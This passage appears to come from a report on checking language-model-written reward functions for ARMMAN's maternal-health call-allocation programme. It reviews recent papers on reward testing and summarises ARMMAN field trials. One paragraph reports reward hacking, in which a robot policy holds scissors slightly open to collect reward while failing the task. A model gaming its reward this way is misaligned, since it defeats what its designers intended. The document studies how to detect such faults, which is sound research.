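Candidate rewards can also be tested too early in training. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, copy a partly trained policy, train each copy briefly with a different candidate reward, and compare the copies on the same score. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cabinet, the ranking of three rewards was unreliable while the policy was still weak and became informative later. Starting with a reward for partial progress and then switching to one closer to the real goal gave an average peak success of 0.389 over eight runs, compared with 0.215 for using the second reward throughout. Final success was 0.163 against 0.022. Wu and colleagues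 treat the difference in peaks with caution because the runs varied widely. Doubling the time spent on the first reward gave a peak of only 0.233.

Comparing candidate reward functions on a common score would detect misweighting only if that score already balanced the groups correctly. The comparison is still useful for DLM, which trains a network for each candidate, because starting every candidate from the same partly trained network would remove differences caused by chance at the start of training. A planner that computes Whittle indices doesn't need this shared starting point.

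*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare count of how often rewards written by language models fail. It examines Eureka, which has a language model rewrite reward code based on training results, and URDP (the *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*) on 20 tasks with simulated robot hands.

| System | Misleading rewards | Rewards with no useful signal |
|---|---|---|
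| Eureka | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| URDP | 4.7% | 12.6% |

A misleading reward function let the robot score highly while failing the task. In one case the function rewarded open scissors, so the robot held them slightly open to keep collecting the reward. These percentages don't apply to the calling programme, where the task is different and flat bonuses are harmless.

To avoid such faults, Yang and colleagues train policies with many randomly drawn weights on the parts of a reward and record how often each policy succeeds. From this they estimate which parts contribute to success, and they tell the language model to leave out the rest. Average success on six new tasks was 0.85, compared with 0.09 when the language model instead guessed these causal relationships from the task description.

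Their sampling of weights resembles the weight test for the calling programme, but it uses success rates to show whether a part of the reward helps to open a pair of scissors. A success rate can't determine how many engaged weeks among other women one engaged week for an older woman is worth.

### Comparing the reward with people's choices

People's choices between outcomes can provide a standard for testing a reward function. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that collects such choices before any policy is run. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a few measurable features of an outcome. The method then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes that differ in at most two features, collects a choice between the outcomes in each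 pair, and finds weights that fit those choices.

A programme could use the same idea to find the ratio it wants. Suppose allocation A gives the favoured group 120 engaged weeks and everyone else 870, while allocation B gives them 100 and 900. A person who chooses A values 20 weeks in the favoured group more than 30 weeks elsewhere, which implies a ratio above 1.5. If the right ratio lies between 1 and 21, five well-chosen questions would narrow it to a range about 0.6 wide, provided the answers are consistent. The programme could then detect misweighting directly by checking whether the reward function's ratio falls within that range.

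Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three of the simulated settings that Pan and colleagues had used, with two known target rewards in each. To measure how well a reward matched the target, they used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025 for people who design rewards. It compares how two reward functions rank the same set of outcomes:

coefficient = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

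The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For an insulin-dosing target that gave priority to health risks, a model that wrote the reward directly from a realistic description scored 0.27. EARS scored 0.85 when a language model used the same description to make the choices. The direct method did no better with a more detailed description, scoring 0.21. Each score is the average of only three runs, and the 0.27 has a standard error of 0.29. EARS did worse than the direct method on one of the traffic targets.

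The choices came from formulas and language models, not from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say a study with experts is still needed to test whether people can judge invented outcomes, some of which may be impossible. For the calling programme, taking the pairs from simulated policies would be safer.

The coefficient itself can detect misweighting, but only with the right set of outcomes. Consider three allocations:

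| Allocation | Engaged weeks, favoured | Engaged weeks, others | Total at 2 to 1 | Total at 21 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 900 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| B | 110 | 870 | 1,090 | 3,180 |
| C | 120 | 820 | 1,060 | 3,340 |

A reward function with a ratio of 2 ranks three allocations A, B, C, and one with a ratio of 21 ranks them C, B, A, so the Kendall coefficient is −1. Suppose the test also includes seven bad allocations, each worse for both groups than the one before and all worse than A, B and C. Both functions put these at the bottom in the same order. Of the 45 pairs, 42 now agree and 3 disagree, so the coefficient rises to 0.87, although the functions still rank A, B and C in opposite orders. A programme should therefore compute the coefficient on good allocations that favour different groups. It also needs a reference ranking, which has to come from the people responsible.

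A numerical distance between the reward functions, such as the one Xu uses, is less informative. Weights of 1 and 5 are a distance of 5 from weights of 2 and 10, although both pairs produce the same calls. When the other group's weight is 1, weights of 3.9 and 4.1 are only 0.2 apart but produce opposite allocations, because the allocation jumps at a ratio of four to one. Dividing all the weights by the general group's weight would fix the first problem but not the second.

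### From the reward to the phone call

A correct reward function may have no effect on anyone if a later step ignores or changes it. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) followed model-written rewards and moves through a system that learns to play Connect Four. They checked whether the reward judgments made sense and reached the learning algorithm, whether the algorithm optimised its stated objective, whether the system played the chosen moves, and whether the test games were independent.

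Problems occurred at each stage. Of 9,954 stored reward judgments, 79.8% pointed in the right direction. In the first batch of experiments, the algorithm found a stored judgment for only 34% or 43% of the positions it looked up, depending on the version. In another part of the system, the stated formula should have given bad results negative weights, but the recorded weights were always positive. When a model proposed an illegal move three times, a fallback rule chose a legal move that missed an immediate win.

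A separate experiment compared three rewards, using a rule-based signal instead of the model's judgments. Players that learned only from the final result won 57.2% of their games. Adding the signal after each move lowered this to 46.7%, and reversing the signal's sign lowered it to 2.8%. The signal influenced learning but didn't improve play. Similarly, if changing a weight in a calling programme changes how calls are allocated, this shows that the weight has an effect, but not that its value is right.

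Luan and colleagues can catch misweighting by checking what a reward means, but only if someone has written down the correct weights. Their other checks are for faults in how the reward is delivered. For ARMMAN, an equivalent delivery check would be to trace a few women from the reward function to their weight, their Whittle index, the weekly list, and the call itself.

Rules outside the reward can stop a priority from taking effect. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which a mother could get only one service call, and only if she had answered an automated message in the previous four weeks. The one-call limit also applied in the deployed system. If a request were made to favour women who are hard to reach by phone, the four-week rule could exclude many of them, whatever weight the reward gave them.

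Under the one-call limit, a programme that calls 210 of its 2,100 women each week would reach everyone within ten weeks, so over a 12-week horizon the reward would determine only who gets called sooner. The usual simulation uses a standard bandit model without this limit, so a programme should add its real eligibility rules before it runs any of the six tests.

### What researchers have tested in the field

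ARMMAN's field trials and deployment used the default reward. The first trial, by Mate and colleagues, lasted seven weeks and compared the bandit planner with two alternatives, no live calls and a fixed rotation. *Decisions and Deployment* gives these results for the cumulative loss of engagement:

| Comparison | Reduction in loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit planner against no calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
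| Bandit planner against rotation | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Rotation against no calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |

There is moderate evidence that the planner works better than making no calls, and weaker evidence that it works better than a simple rotation. Still, rotation had no detectable effect, which suggests that the choice of whom to call matters.

The trial by Dasgupta and colleagues was larger, with 34,453 registered mothers, and tested whether more listening led to healthier behaviour. Listening time rose by 3.6% among the women the planner called and fell by 8.5% among comparable women in the control group. In a later survey of women from the first two of three enrolment cohorts, 30.6% of the called women were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4% of the others (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). The called women scored 0.836 on knowing their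 baby's birth weight, compared with 0.766 for the others (p = 0.008).

These results are encouraging but less firm than the paper's conclusion suggests. Its tables list 22 comparisons for these cohorts, and we would expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to its higher initial listening rate. Also, of the 4,495 women selected for a service call, the comparison included only the 3,469 who answered. The control group had no equivalent filter, so the called group may have contained more women who were easy to reach and already more attentive.

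Neither Behari and colleagues nor Verma and colleagues, in *Balancing Act*, report deploying rewards that favour particular groups. In their April 2026 account of the five-year project, Verma and colleagues mention steering by language models only as further research. Models newer than Gemini Pro may write better reward functions, but checking this would require rerunning the same requests.

Each week, Dasgupta and colleagues ran the planner on their control group and recorded which women it would have called, without calling them. As a cautious next step, a programme could test a new reward function in the same way. It could keep calling women from the default list, produce a second list with the new function, and have health workers examine the names that differ. This would test the function on current data and with real eligibility rules, without depriving any woman of a call.

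Measuring the effect on engagement would still require a trial, and probably a large one. Suppose two pools of 3,000 women each get 300 calls a week, and a priority moves 150 of the calls in one pool to a favoured group of 1,000. If each call raises engagement by 0.05 and 40% of the gain carries over from week to week, the group would eventually have about 12 more engaged women, or 1.25 percentage points. The difference between two groups of 1,000 has a standard error of about 2.2 points in any one week. A trial as large as ARMMAN's second one could easily miss the gain unless it averaged the results over many weeks.
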